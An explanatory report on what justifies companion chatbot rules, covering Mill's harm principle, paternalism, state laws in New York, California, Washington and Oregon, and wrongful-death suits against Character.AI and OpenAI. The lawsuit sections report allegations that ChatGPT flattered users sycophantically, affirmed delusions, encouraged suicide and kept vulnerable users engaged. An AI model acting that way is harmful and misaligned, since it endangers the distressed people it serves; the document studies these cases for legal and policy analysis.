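# What justifies companion chatbot rules that protect users from themselves

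## Companion chatbots and the problem of protecting people from themselves

A companion chatbot is an AI system that converses in a human-like way and can sustain a relationship with a user over many sessions. People use them as friends, romantic partners, mentors and listeners. Some have tens of millions of active users, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence produced with guidance from more than 100 experts.

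Since 2025, US states have begun to regulate companion chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counted twelve states with such laws, three already in force and nine due to start in 2027. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reported a further New York law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in October 2026. The duties fall on the operator, the company that makes a companion chatbot available to users. An operator must typically show AI-status reminders, which tell users that they are talking to software, not a person. It must also run a crisis protocol, a procedure for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm, withholding harmful content and referring the user to a crisis line. Some states also require break reminders, which suggest that the user stop for a while.

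These duties protect users largely from something they have chosen to do and often want to keep doing. Like helmet laws and drug laws, they raise an old question in political philosophy about when a state may protect people from their own choices. In the interviews for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), people with AI companions expressed conditional and ambivalent views on regulation, since many had experienced harm and still valued the companionship.

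### How companion chatbots work

People have become attached to conversational software for as long as it has existed. Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment* describes ELIZA, a simple program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 to imitate a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what the user typed. The strength of people's reactions shocked him. Today's companion chatbots run on large language models, which can reply fluently to almost anything, and operators add a persona and memory.

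The persona describes a character's name, history, temperament and way of speaking. The software sends this description to the model along with the user's messages, and the model writes in character. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) distinguishes AI companions from other conversational AI by their offer of social companionship, and notes that users can often choose the companion's background, avatar and voice as well.

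Memory takes more engineering, because a language model on its own retains nothing from one conversation to the next. *ZifaMem* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that summarizes each session, stores particular episodes separately, and merges what it has gathered into a running profile of the user. When the user returns, such a system can give the relevant pieces to the model. This raised scores for emotional intelligence by 11.4% compared with giving the model the complete raw history. The company ran the test itself and used a language model as the judge, so the result is better evidence of what developers are aiming for than of what users feel.

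Companion chatbots also tend to match the user's mood, answering a sad message with sympathy and an excited one with excitement, because the model generates each reply from what the user has just written. Training can push this too far. Bengio and colleagues explain that a model that developers have trained too hard on human approval may become sycophantic, meaning that its answers follow the user's stated preferences at the expense of accuracy. This may do no damage in a chat about a bad day at work, but it could if the user believes that the neighbours are sending coded messages.

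*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) argues that these features together produce a feeling of reciprocity. The study analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that a classifier had judged relevant to teenagers. The writers described comfort, a place to explore who they were, and practice for difficult conversations, but also dependence and trouble at school. They knew the companion was artificial but still felt guilt when it seemed hurt by their absence, or grief when it lost its memory of them. AI-status reminders therefore tell such users something they already know. Reddit posts cannot be used to estimate how common these experiences are, and nobody verified the writers' ages. In *The Law of Attachment*, Clare Huntington, a law professor at Columbia, similarly thinks attachment is a bigger danger than confusion. She says users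 feel that they have a relationship with a chatbot when "they're actually in a relationship with a tech company."

The company generally earns its income from subscriptions and advertising. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) has unusually frank accounts of how small developers make money. Noé Campo, who runs a site called Seewa AI, allows ten free messages a day and then charges $12.49 or $24.99 a month. He also built a system that emails users who have been silent for several days, with lines such as "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?" These emails are an example of engagement design, which means features intended to make users stay longer or come back more often. Minh Luong, who built the platform OpenCharacter, told the Bureau that all the incentives favour designs that increase the time people spend.

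That is a little too simple, because computing costs also rise with every exchange, as PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points out. Liu (2026), in *一家AI明星公司申请破产*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives a former chief executive's figures for Character.AI, the best-known companion app: more than 20 million monthly users, an average of 75 minutes a day per user, and revenue of a little over $30 million a year. That is roughly $1.50 a year for each monthly user. In October 2026 the company filed for bankruptcy and sought a buyer, citing its "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026); the service kept running. Revenue grows with use only where use leads to subscriptions or advertising. Under a flat monthly fee, an extra hour from a subscriber adds cost but no revenue. The operator needs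 users attached enough to renew, which need not mean keeping them on the app for as many hours as possible.

Many people also find companionship in general assistants such as ChatGPT. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) found that most one-sided emotional relationships with AI involved general-purpose tools rather than products built for companionship. Some users deliberately make an assistant their partner. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community, describes people who write custom instructions to keep a ChatGPT companion's personality stable between sessions, and who mourn when its chat history disappears. Bengio and colleagues cite research on others who formed relationships with an assistant unintentionally while using it for work. They also report OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment. That would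 be about a million people, based on their report's figure of some 700 million weekly users.

Companion chatbots overlap with general assistants, which makes the category hard to define. Because the two increasingly run on the same underlying software, *A Life of Its Own* (2026) distinguishes companions by their relational purpose and the settings that serve it. In its 2025 inquiry into chatbots acting as companions, the US Federal Trade Commission sent orders to OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta as well as to Character.AI's parent company. Most state companion chatbot laws, by contrast, exempt systems whose primary purpose is not companionship, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

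### The harm principle

The classic objection to protecting people from themselves comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Under Mill's harm principle, society may use power over a competent adult, against that adult's will, only to prevent harm to others. Mill wrote that the person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." The principle covers the pressure of public opinion as well as legal penalties.

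Mill limited the harm principle to people "in the maturity of their faculties" and expressly excluded children and young people below the legal age of adulthood. He argued that those who still need the care of others must also be protected from their own actions. A rule that keeps a 15-year-old off a companion app at night therefore does not violate the harm principle, though it may be wrong for other reasons. The same rule for a 40-year-old does violate it, unless someone can show that her use harms other people or that something impaired her choice.

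Mill also thought a person's own good was a strong reason to argue with him, persuade him or plead with him, though not to force him. To the user, a notice with the words "you are talking to software" seems much more like an argument than like force, but the state does force the operator to show it.

### Paternalism and voluntariness

Paternalism is interference with a person's choice for that person's own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, by Gerald Dworkin, gives three conditions: one party interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, does so without the other's consent, and does so only because it believes the interference will make the other better off or otherwise serve that person's interests or values. An everyday example is a town that forbids swimming when no lifeguard is on duty.

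The word "only" in the last condition causes difficulty. Dworkin asks what to say of a law that a legislature passed for paternalistic reasons when other reasons would have justified it, and he does not settle the question. Companion chatbot laws may well raise the same question, since one clause can rest on several grounds.

The laws bind operators in order to protect users. Dworkin calls this impure paternalism and gives the example of a ban on making cigarettes. The ban restrains manufacturers, but its basic justification is still paternalistic, because smokers consent to the risk, provided they have the relevant information. If buyers lack that information, or the seller has manipulated their judgment, their consent counts for less and the ban starts to look like ordinary protection of one person from another.

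Soft paternalism permits interference only when a choice is not voluntary enough to count as the person's own, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. A tattooist who sends a drunk customer home, and does the tattoo the next day if the customer still wants it, is a soft paternalist. Hard paternalism permits interference for a person's good even when the choice is fully voluntary. A helmet law is hard paternalism when the police apply it to a motorcyclist who knows the accident figures and still prefers to ride without a helmet. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, who worked out the soft position in most detail, did not consider it paternalism at all, because he thought a choice that is not voluntary is no more the person's own than a stranger's choice would be.

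The soft position depends on voluntariness, the degree to which a choice is informed, unimpaired, uncoerced and unmanipulated. Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that, on Feinberg's account, a choice is less voluntary when someone forces it, when it rests on a factual mistake or bad reasoning, or when the person makes it hastily or in an emotional state unsuited to clear thought. Someone who buys a used car after a mechanic has inspected it chooses more voluntarily than someone who buys it on the spot because the seller has wound back the odometer. Feinberg asked only that a choice be voluntary *enough*, and he required more voluntariness as the possible harm grew larger and harder to undo. By that standard, a person may spend an evening with a chatbot on a whim, but a decision to die must be much more voluntary.

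### Five justifications and five test cases

A state might defend its companion chatbot rules on five grounds. Minors have not reached the maturity that the harm principle presupposes, so the state may protect them from their own choices much as parents do. An adult in crisis or in the grip of a delusion may not be choosing voluntarily, in which case interference doesn't override a choice that is really their own. Even a voluntary choice can damage the person's later self, and Mill would not let people sell themselves into slavery. The operator may be wronging its users by deceiving or manipulating them, in which case the rule stops one party from harming another. Finally, the state may openly override a competent adult's free choice, arguing that the good at stake is large and the intrusion small.

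A justification that works for one user may fail for another, and a law based on the wrong justification will cover too many people or too few. The five imagined users below are test cases for every justification.

- A 15-year-old chats with a companion chatbot for four hours a night. Her parents believe that she is asleep.
- A 23-year-old in a suicidal crisis tells the chatbot that he wants to die. He did not want to a month ago, and nobody can yet tell whether he will want to a month from now.
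- A 50-year-old has developed delusions, and the chatbot affirms them. He does not think that anything is wrong and has not asked for help.
- A 40-year-old spends five hours a day with a companion that she knows to be software. She is content, has thought about how she uses her time, and would choose the same again.
- A terminally ill adult lives where assisted dying is legal and wants to discuss ending life. This person is looking for a conversation about the decision and does not want the chatbot to respond with a hotline number.

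The 23-year-old and the terminally ill adult could type the same sentence, and a crisis protocol that relies on that sentence alone would refer them both to the same hotline. The 15-year-old and the 40-year-old are both far from typical. Luong told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that the average OpenCharacter user spent about 30 minutes a day on the platform and the top 1% spent three to four hours, so the contented 40-year-old would stand out even among its heaviest users. But a small share of users can still be many people. Bengio and colleagues cite platform data in which about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of an acute mental health crisis, such as psychosis or mania, which they calculate to be roughly 490,000 people. The figure counts people who used ChatGPT while unwell, and doesn't establish whether the chatbot contributed to their condition.

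## The lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots

In October 2024 a mother brought the first wrongful-death suit in the United States against an AI company. Dozens of suits have followed, most about ChatGPT. Much of what the public knows about these deaths comes from complaints, in which plaintiffs' lawyers set out what they hope to prove. The companies have settled some cases and are fighting the rest. No court appears to have decided yet whether a chatbot caused anyone's death.

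### The Character.AI cases

Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in 2024, at age 14. He had been struggling with his mental health, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in a federal court in Florida. She alleged that her son had fallen victim to one of its chatbots, a *Game of Thrones* character with which he had sexualized conversations. Fortune (2026) lists the claims in her case and related cases as negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and product liability.

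In 2025 the judge let most of Garcia's claims go forward. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the judge treated the app as a product because Garcia challenged specific design features, and was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output is protected speech. The judge also refused to allow an immediate appeal.

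Garcia's case settled before it reached a jury. A court filing on January 7, 2026 announced the settlement between Garcia and Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had hired the founders. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, ABC 17 News reported. The filings contain neither an admission of liability nor the settlement terms. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or show good cause to reopen it. As a result, no higher court has reviewed the ruling that a chatbot can be a product.

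Character.AI's bankruptcy in October 2026 could make it harder for anyone with an unpaid claim to collect. The company owed more than $50 million, and Disney made an opening bid of $20 million for its assets, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In December the company announced that a buyer had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. A Chapter 11 filing normally freezes lawsuits against the bankrupt company and makes plaintiffs wait with its other creditors, but it does not normally protect co-defendants such as Google. The bankruptcy's effect on the families who settled is unclear, because nobody has disclosed whether the defendants had already paid them.

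### The first suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. He had started using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes. His parents allege that the chatbot cut him off from the people close to him and became his "suicide coach". According to their complaint, which Bloomberg Law covered in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), Adam mentioned suicide more than 200 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times.

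On November 6, 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, which had also represented Garcia, filed seven more suits in California. Eight days later they asked the state's courts to put one judge in charge of all eight cases. Their petition, which accompanies San Francisco County Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), describes these users:

| User | Age | Alleged harm |
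|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine | 16 | Death by suicide |
| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | Death by suicide |
| Zane Shamblin | 23 | Death by suicide |
| Joshua Enneking | 26 | Death by suicide |
| Joe Ceccanti | 48 | Death by suicide |
| Jacob Irwin | 30 | Delusions and suicidal thoughts |
| Hannah Madden | 32 | Delusions and suicidal thoughts |
| Allan Brooks | 48 | Delusions |

Three of the five people who died were adults. A rule for minors alone would have covered Raine and Lacey and done nothing for Shamblin, Enneking or Ceccanti. (The petition also gives Enneking's age as 32 in one place, which looks like a slip carried over from Madden's entry.)

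All eight cases concern one model, GPT-4o, and harm that the plaintiffs date to April 2025 or later. Their lawyers blame ChatGPT's recall of intimate details, its human-like mannerisms, its sycophancy, its tendency to keep conversations going and its availability at any hour. A companion app might well advertise any of these features except the sycophancy. But ChatGPT is a general assistant, so it may fall outside most state companion chatbot laws.

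Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, a summary by the family's lawyers, describes an hours-long final exchange between ChatGPT and the Shamblins' 23-year-old son. In the lawyers' account, ChatGPT encouraged him to end his life and repeatedly asked him whether it was time. His parents were the first plaintiffs to accuse OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of manslaughter.

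OpenAI supported the request to coordinate the cases. Matthew Raine opposed it, as did First County Bank, the plaintiff in a case about a murder. Judge Stephen Murphy granted it, and his order of February 3, 2026 lists twelve cases under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431. Under coordination, a single judge manages the evidence-gathering and the common legal arguments, but each case is still decided on its own facts and may have its own trial. He also paused every case, including the Raines', the oldest, until a new judge took over.

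That judge is now Ethan Schulman. In August 2026 he approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, who are suing OpenAI and Microsoft, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The proceeding had grown to 33 suits by December 1, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The court does not appear to have set a trial date.

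### The Soelberg cases

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former tech worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates blame ChatGPT in lawsuits. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued in California state court, and that case is now part of JCCP 5431. Emily Lyons, who represents Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court in December 2025. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports her allegation that ChatGPT told Soelberg that he was not crazy, that someone had put computer chips in his brain, and that his mother was trying to kill him.

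OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause Lyons's case because the state court was already dealing with the same events. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026, reasoning that the cases raise different questions because a chatbot's part in a man's violence toward someone else is "not necessarily coextensive" with its part in his suicide. In this procedural ruling, Seeborg did not decide whether ChatGPT caused either death.

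Mill drew the same distinction. Adams was not the user and had accepted no risk, so a rule that might have saved her prevents harm to others, which is enough to justify it under the harm principle. To justify the same rule as protection for Soelberg, the state would have to show that his choices were not fully his own. Both justifications may well hold, because the delusions Lyons describes would have endangered Soelberg's mother and undermined his own judgment.

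### The filings of 2026

In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI in California over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. On July 1 a California man with bipolar disorder sued over his own suicide attempt. He alleges that ChatGPT deepened delusions he had shared with it, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

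A larger wave of lawsuits came in October, including one over Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. In a press release from Tech Justice Law (2026), his family's lawyers describe him as a healthy boy with no history of mental illness. They allege that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was suffering. According to Focal News, the suit also alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when Mathias began to express suicidal thoughts in late March, and that it complied on April 22 when he asked for help scheduling social media posts to appear after his death. Two other new plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of conversation with ChatGPT made them psychotic, and both are recovering.

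States have sued as well as families. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and on October 14 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight separate but coordinated suits. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main charge is that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not.

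### What the plaintiffs must prove

Most of the private suits rest on product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective goods. Liability is "strict", meaning a manufacturer can owe damages even if it was careful. This gives OpenAI a reason to deny that ChatGPT is a product, and in the coordinated cases it calls ChatGPT a "software-based service". Courts have typically viewed software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The Garcia ruling treated a chatbot app as a product, but it came from a federal trial court in Florida and does not bind a California judge.

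If ChatGPT is a product, the plaintiffs can argue that its design is defective. California has two tests for a defective design, which its Supreme Court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). The first is whether the product performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or foreseeable way. The Raines argue that ChatGPT failed this test. The second is whether the design's dangers outweigh its benefits, taking account of safer designs that the maker could have used. That comparison may be difficult for a language model. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the rival company Anthropic, explaining that nobody programs a particular sentence into a generative model and that its developers cannot say precisely why it produced one word rather than another. Still, a plaintiff can point to features that the company did choose, such as memory,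 and to safeguards that it could have added, such as a hard stop when a user describes a plan to die.

A product's design can be defective even if the user was careless, provided that the carelessness was foreseeable. A saw without a blade guard is one example. Most of the chatbot plaintiffs go further and argue that the user was manipulated, and wanted to keep talking partly because of the chatbot's design. If they can prove that, the company cannot easily reply that the user freely chose to continue.

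A failure-to-warn claim depends on the buyer having been misinformed. The plaintiff must show that the company knew or should have known of a danger that ordinary users would not recognize, that it gave no adequate warning, and that the lack of a warning contributed to the harm. Mathias Habib's father, Charbel, told reporters he believes that his son would have stayed away from ChatGPT if he had known it was risky, according to Focal News. The theory suits someone deciding whether to start using a chatbot, or a parent deciding whether to allow it. It is weaker for a user who is already suicidal or deluded, who may read the warning and dismiss it. A reminder that the chatbot is an AI may not be enough either, because a user can know that ChatGPT is software without knowing that long conversations with it might be dangerous.

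In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death, which fits this description better than any of the suicides. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Nothing in that account suggests that she wanted to die. If the allegation is true, she based a decision about her own treatment on bad information, and correcting that information would have respected her wishes.

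Negligence applies to both products and services, so a negligence claim can proceed even if OpenAI persuades a court that its chatbot is a service rather than a product. The plaintiff has to prove that the company owed the user reasonable care, that it failed to provide it, and that this failure caused the injury. The care required depends on whom the company should have expected to use its software. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so it should have expected some to be children or people with psychotic illness. The user in a negligence case is therefore usually a child or a sick person whom a careful company would have planned for.

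Four of the families in the original petition, those of Lacey, Shamblin, Enneking and Ceccanti, also rely on a criminal statute. Section 401(a) of the California Penal Code makes it a felony for anyone who "deliberately aids, advises, or encourages another to commit suicide". The families invoke the statute in their civil suits against OpenAI through negligence per se, a doctrine under which a court presumes that a defendant was negligent if it broke a law meant to protect people like the victim from that kind of injury.

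Unlike the other theories, this one does not require a flaw in the user's choice. The crime is the same whether the person who died was 15 or 50, deluded or lucid. The main exception is for conduct that complies with California's assisted-dying law, so the statute already separates two test cases, the 23-year-old in crisis and the terminally ill adult following a legal procedure.

The difficulty is proving that someone acted "deliberately". In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court rejected a claim by the family of a 19-year-old who had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. The court relied partly on free speech, but it also found that the musicians had taken no direct part in the events of his death and had not intended it. A chatbot exchange is much more direct than a song, since the software writes each message in reply to what one person has just typed.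 Intent is harder to prove, because a language model is not a legal person that can commit a felony. The families would have to show a deliberate act by OpenAI or its executives, who presumably did not know that Zane Shamblin existed. This may be why his parents added manslaughter, which in its involuntary form requires extreme carelessness with human life but no intent to kill.

The attorneys general have an easier task in one respect, because a state that sues over deceptive claims generally has to show that the claims were misleading, not that they led to any particular death. The state can treat users and parents as misinformed buyers, whatever their mental state. In some of their allegations, the states also portray users as manipulated. Bernard and Hendrix note that the states present the models' sycophancy and imitation of emotion as tools for building dependency.

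### Why suicide used to break the chain of causation

Every private suit over a suicide has to connect the company's conduct to the dead person's own act. American courts long held that suicide broke that causal connection. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881), a passenger hurt in a train collision became mentally disturbed and killed himself eight months later. His estate lost in the US Supreme Court, which regarded his own act as the proximate cause of his death, meaning the cause that the law treats as responsible.

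The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré described the idea behind such rulings in *Causation in the Law* (1959). When a person acts freely, deliberately and with knowledge of the facts, we usually trace the result back to that act and no further. This resembles Feinberg's account of a voluntary choice. The traditional rule therefore treated every suicide as soft paternalism treats only voluntary ones, even Scheffer's, though he was plainly unwell.

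Courts have since made exceptions, and the chatbot plaintiffs need at least one of them. Under one, a defendant can be liable if its negligence caused a mental illness so severe that the person did not understand the act or could not resist the impulse. The petition in the California cases seems to have been written with this exception in mind, because it attributes all five deaths to harms "such as AI-related delusional disorder". That phrase fits Soelberg's delusions well, but it fits less well when a user was depressed and still understood what he was doing. In those cases, the plaintiffs' lawyers will need either strong medical evidence or a different exception.

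A suicide also may not break the chain of causation if the defendant intended to cause suffering. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a defendant who deliberately causes serious mental distress may be liable for a resulting suicide even if the victim was not insane. This exception does not help the chatbot plaintiffs much, because they accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to flatter its users, not of intending to distress them.

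Hospitals and jails are another exception because they have custody of people and a duty to keep them safe. The leading California case suggests that a close relationship alone does not create such a duty. *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) concerned a 24-year-old who killed himself after counselling from pastors who knew he was suicidal. The state's Supreme Court ruled that the pastors, who were not therapists, had no legal duty to prevent his death. OpenAI could make a similar argument about a chatbot that a user treated as a confidant. The plaintiffs' best answer is that the pastors were accused only of doing too little, whereas ChatGPT allegedly made things worse. On that view, the claim that ChatGPT failed to alert anyone about Mathias Habib is weaker than the claim that it drew him toward death.

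A broader argument relies on foreseeability. If a design was careless because of the risk of suicide, it would be odd to excuse the company because the suicide happened. The criminal ban on encouraging suicide supports this argument, since it would be useless in a wrongful-death case if suicide always cancelled liability.

Habib's case shows how these requirements can conflict. His good health helps to rule out other causes, but it also makes his death look more like a reasoned choice, for which the old rule would hold him responsible. His youth resolves much of this conflict. Matthew Bergman, one of the family's lawyers, stresses that the discussions were "far beyond his age and maturity". In effect, he is arguing that a 15-year-old's reasoning about whether to live should not break the causal chain. Lawyers for a healthy 40-year-old who had the same conversations could not make that argument.

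### OpenAI's defence in the Raine case

OpenAI answered the Raines' complaint on November 25, 2025, calling Adam's death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company cited his full chat history, in which he wrote that he had shown significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he first used ChatGPT. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that OpenAI also cited messages in which he described repeatedly reaching out to people he trusted in the days and weeks before his death. OpenAI accused the family of quoting selectively from the logs.

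Evidence that Adam Raine was already ill weakens the claim that ChatGPT made him suicidal, but ChatGPT could still have made him worse. Under California law, the defendant's conduct must be a substantial factor in the harm, though not necessarily the only one, and a victim's existing vulnerability generally doesn't excuse the defendant. Adam's earlier illness may even help the Raines show that the danger was foreseeable, particularly if he told ChatGPT about it.

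OpenAI also attributes Adam's death to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", in a passage TechSpot quotes, and notes that its terms of service prohibit users from seeking advice about suicide or self-harm. Misuse is a defence in product liability when the maker could not have foreseen it, but OpenAI evidently foresaw this use, since its terms prohibited it. OpenAI also treats Adam as a responsible adult who broke an agreement, though he was 16 and, on the company's own account, had been ill for years.

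The most important fact for companion chatbot rules is that, by OpenAI's count, ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times. A jury could take this as proof that the safeguards worked and he ignored them, or conclude that the software detected a crisis more than 100 times and continued the conversation each time. State laws typically require a crisis protocol centred on a referral, but Adam had already received many referrals, and another probably would not have saved him.

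## What the state laws require, and the reasons lawmakers gave

Three of the five users who died in the first California cases were adults, but the state laws focus on minors. New York, California, Washington and Oregon all require a crisis protocol for users of every age. Beyond that, they require little more for adults than a notice that the chatbot is software, and California and Oregon often do not require even the notice.

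New York's law took effect first, on November 5, 2025. California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed that October, took effect on January 1, 2026. Some summaries give the wrong date for California. The *California Tech Legislation Roundup* from the privacy group EPIC lists July 1, 2027, which is when operators must begin reporting their crisis referrals to the state. Washington's HB 2225 and Oregon's SB 1546 passed in March 2026, and both take effect on January 1, 2027.

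### Which chatbots the laws cover

Under the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), an AI companion is a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) has nearly the same test. A system must do all three to qualify, so one that never asks unprompted questions about emotions seems to fall outside both laws, no matter how attached its users become.

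California and Washington define companion chatbots by what they can do. California's SB 243 (unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, 2025) covers any system that responds in a human-like way, can meet a user's "social needs" and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) leaves out the social needs condition. In *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026), a chart for the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), Gluck points out that defining companions by capability may cover tutoring software and other general tools.

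The exemptions matter most for ChatGPT, the chatbot in most of the lawsuits. New York exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, and OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is one. California exempts a productivity tool only if people use it for nothing else. In Washington, even a pure productivity tool can lose its exemption if it sustains a relationship with the user and tends to provoke emotion. The California and Washington laws therefore probably cover ChatGPT, although many other states exempt general assistants.

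### What operators owe to every user

The table shows the duties as the four legislatures first enacted them.

| Duty | New York (2025) | California SB 243 | Washington HB 2225 | Oregon SB 1546 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-status reminder | All users, at the start and every 3 hours | All users, if a reasonable person would be misled; minors every 3 hours | All users, at the start and every 3 hours; minors every hour | All users, if a reasonable person would think the chatbot human; minors every 3 hours |
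| Break reminder | None | Minors only, every 3 hours | None | Minors only, every 3 hours |
| Crisis protocol | All users | All users | All users | All users |
| Limits on engagement design | None | None | Minors only | Minors only |
| Limits on sexual content | None | Minors only | Minors only | Minors only |

New York and Washington require the AI-status reminder regardless of what the user believes. New York operators must give a notice at the start of an interaction, though they need not do so more than once a day, and another at least every three hours while the interaction continues, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). California and Oregon require the notice for adults only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. A company that advertises an "AI girlfriend" can plausibly argue that no reasonable person would. If the contented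 40-year-old, who already knows she is talking to an AI, spent her five hours in one sitting, she would see two notices a day in New York or Washington and probably none in California or Oregon.

Washington's law also requires operators to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, whether the user is an adult or a minor. The law has no exception for users who ask for the pretence, so an adult who wants a companion that stays in character as a human may be unable to get one. This is one of the few clauses in the four laws that limit what a competent adult can choose.

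The crisis protocols apply to all users but differ in how much they require. The simplest, in the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect talk of suicide or self-harm and, when they find it, refer the user to a service such as the 988 crisis line. California's protocol must also prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. Washington's must cover eating disorders and keep the chatbot from encouraging self-harm or describing how to do it.

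Only Oregon's law covers users who keep talking about suicide after receiving a referral. Operators there must use clinical best practice to decide on "additional intervention." This clause comes closest to addressing what went wrong in the case of Adam Raine, who by OpenAI's account had received many referrals. But the legislature did not define the intervention. FPF's *The Rest of the West* (2026) contrasts the clause with an unsuccessful Virginia bill, SB 796, which would have required operators to make reasonable efforts to alert emergency services or the police in some high-risk situations. An Oregon operator could perhaps comply by having the chatbot ask more careful questions or by bringing in a human.

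Oregon also lets a chatbot refer anyone under 25, including the suicidal 23-year-old, to a youthline (a peer-support service for young people) instead of the 988 line. No other provision in the four laws depends on an adult's age.

No crisis protocol in the four laws covers delusions. If the 50-year-old whose chatbot affirms his delusions never mentions suicide, the laws require the operator, at most, to remind him that he is talking to an AI. The protocols therefore don't address a large part of the litigation, including Allan Brooks's case, which concerns only delusions. Reminding Brooks that ChatGPT is software would not have contradicted his false belief, which was about something else.

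The terminally ill adult, by contrast, could get an unwanted referral in all four states by asking about ending life. California, Oregon and Washington allow assisted dying under statutes that do not count such a death as suicide. A lawyer could therefore argue that a patient who asks about the procedure is not expressing suicidal thoughts. But the chatbot laws contain no such exception, and an operator that wrongly withholds a referral faces a far worse outcome than one that sends an unwanted hotline number.

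All three West Coast states require operators to publish their protocols. Washington and Oregon operators must also publish the number of referrals they make, while California operators must report it to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which posts the data. These figures will show how often the software detected something, but not whether the user called.

### The duties that protect only minors

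None of the four laws requires break reminders for adults. California's SB 243 requires them at least every three hours for users the operator knows are minors. Operators must provide these reminders "by default", which suggests that users may switch them off. Oregon uses the same interval, but the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *SB 1546* originally required a reminder every hour, and lawmakers lengthened the interval before the bill passed. Washington does not require break reminders even for minors, but it does require operators to stop chatbots from discouraging minors who want to take a break.

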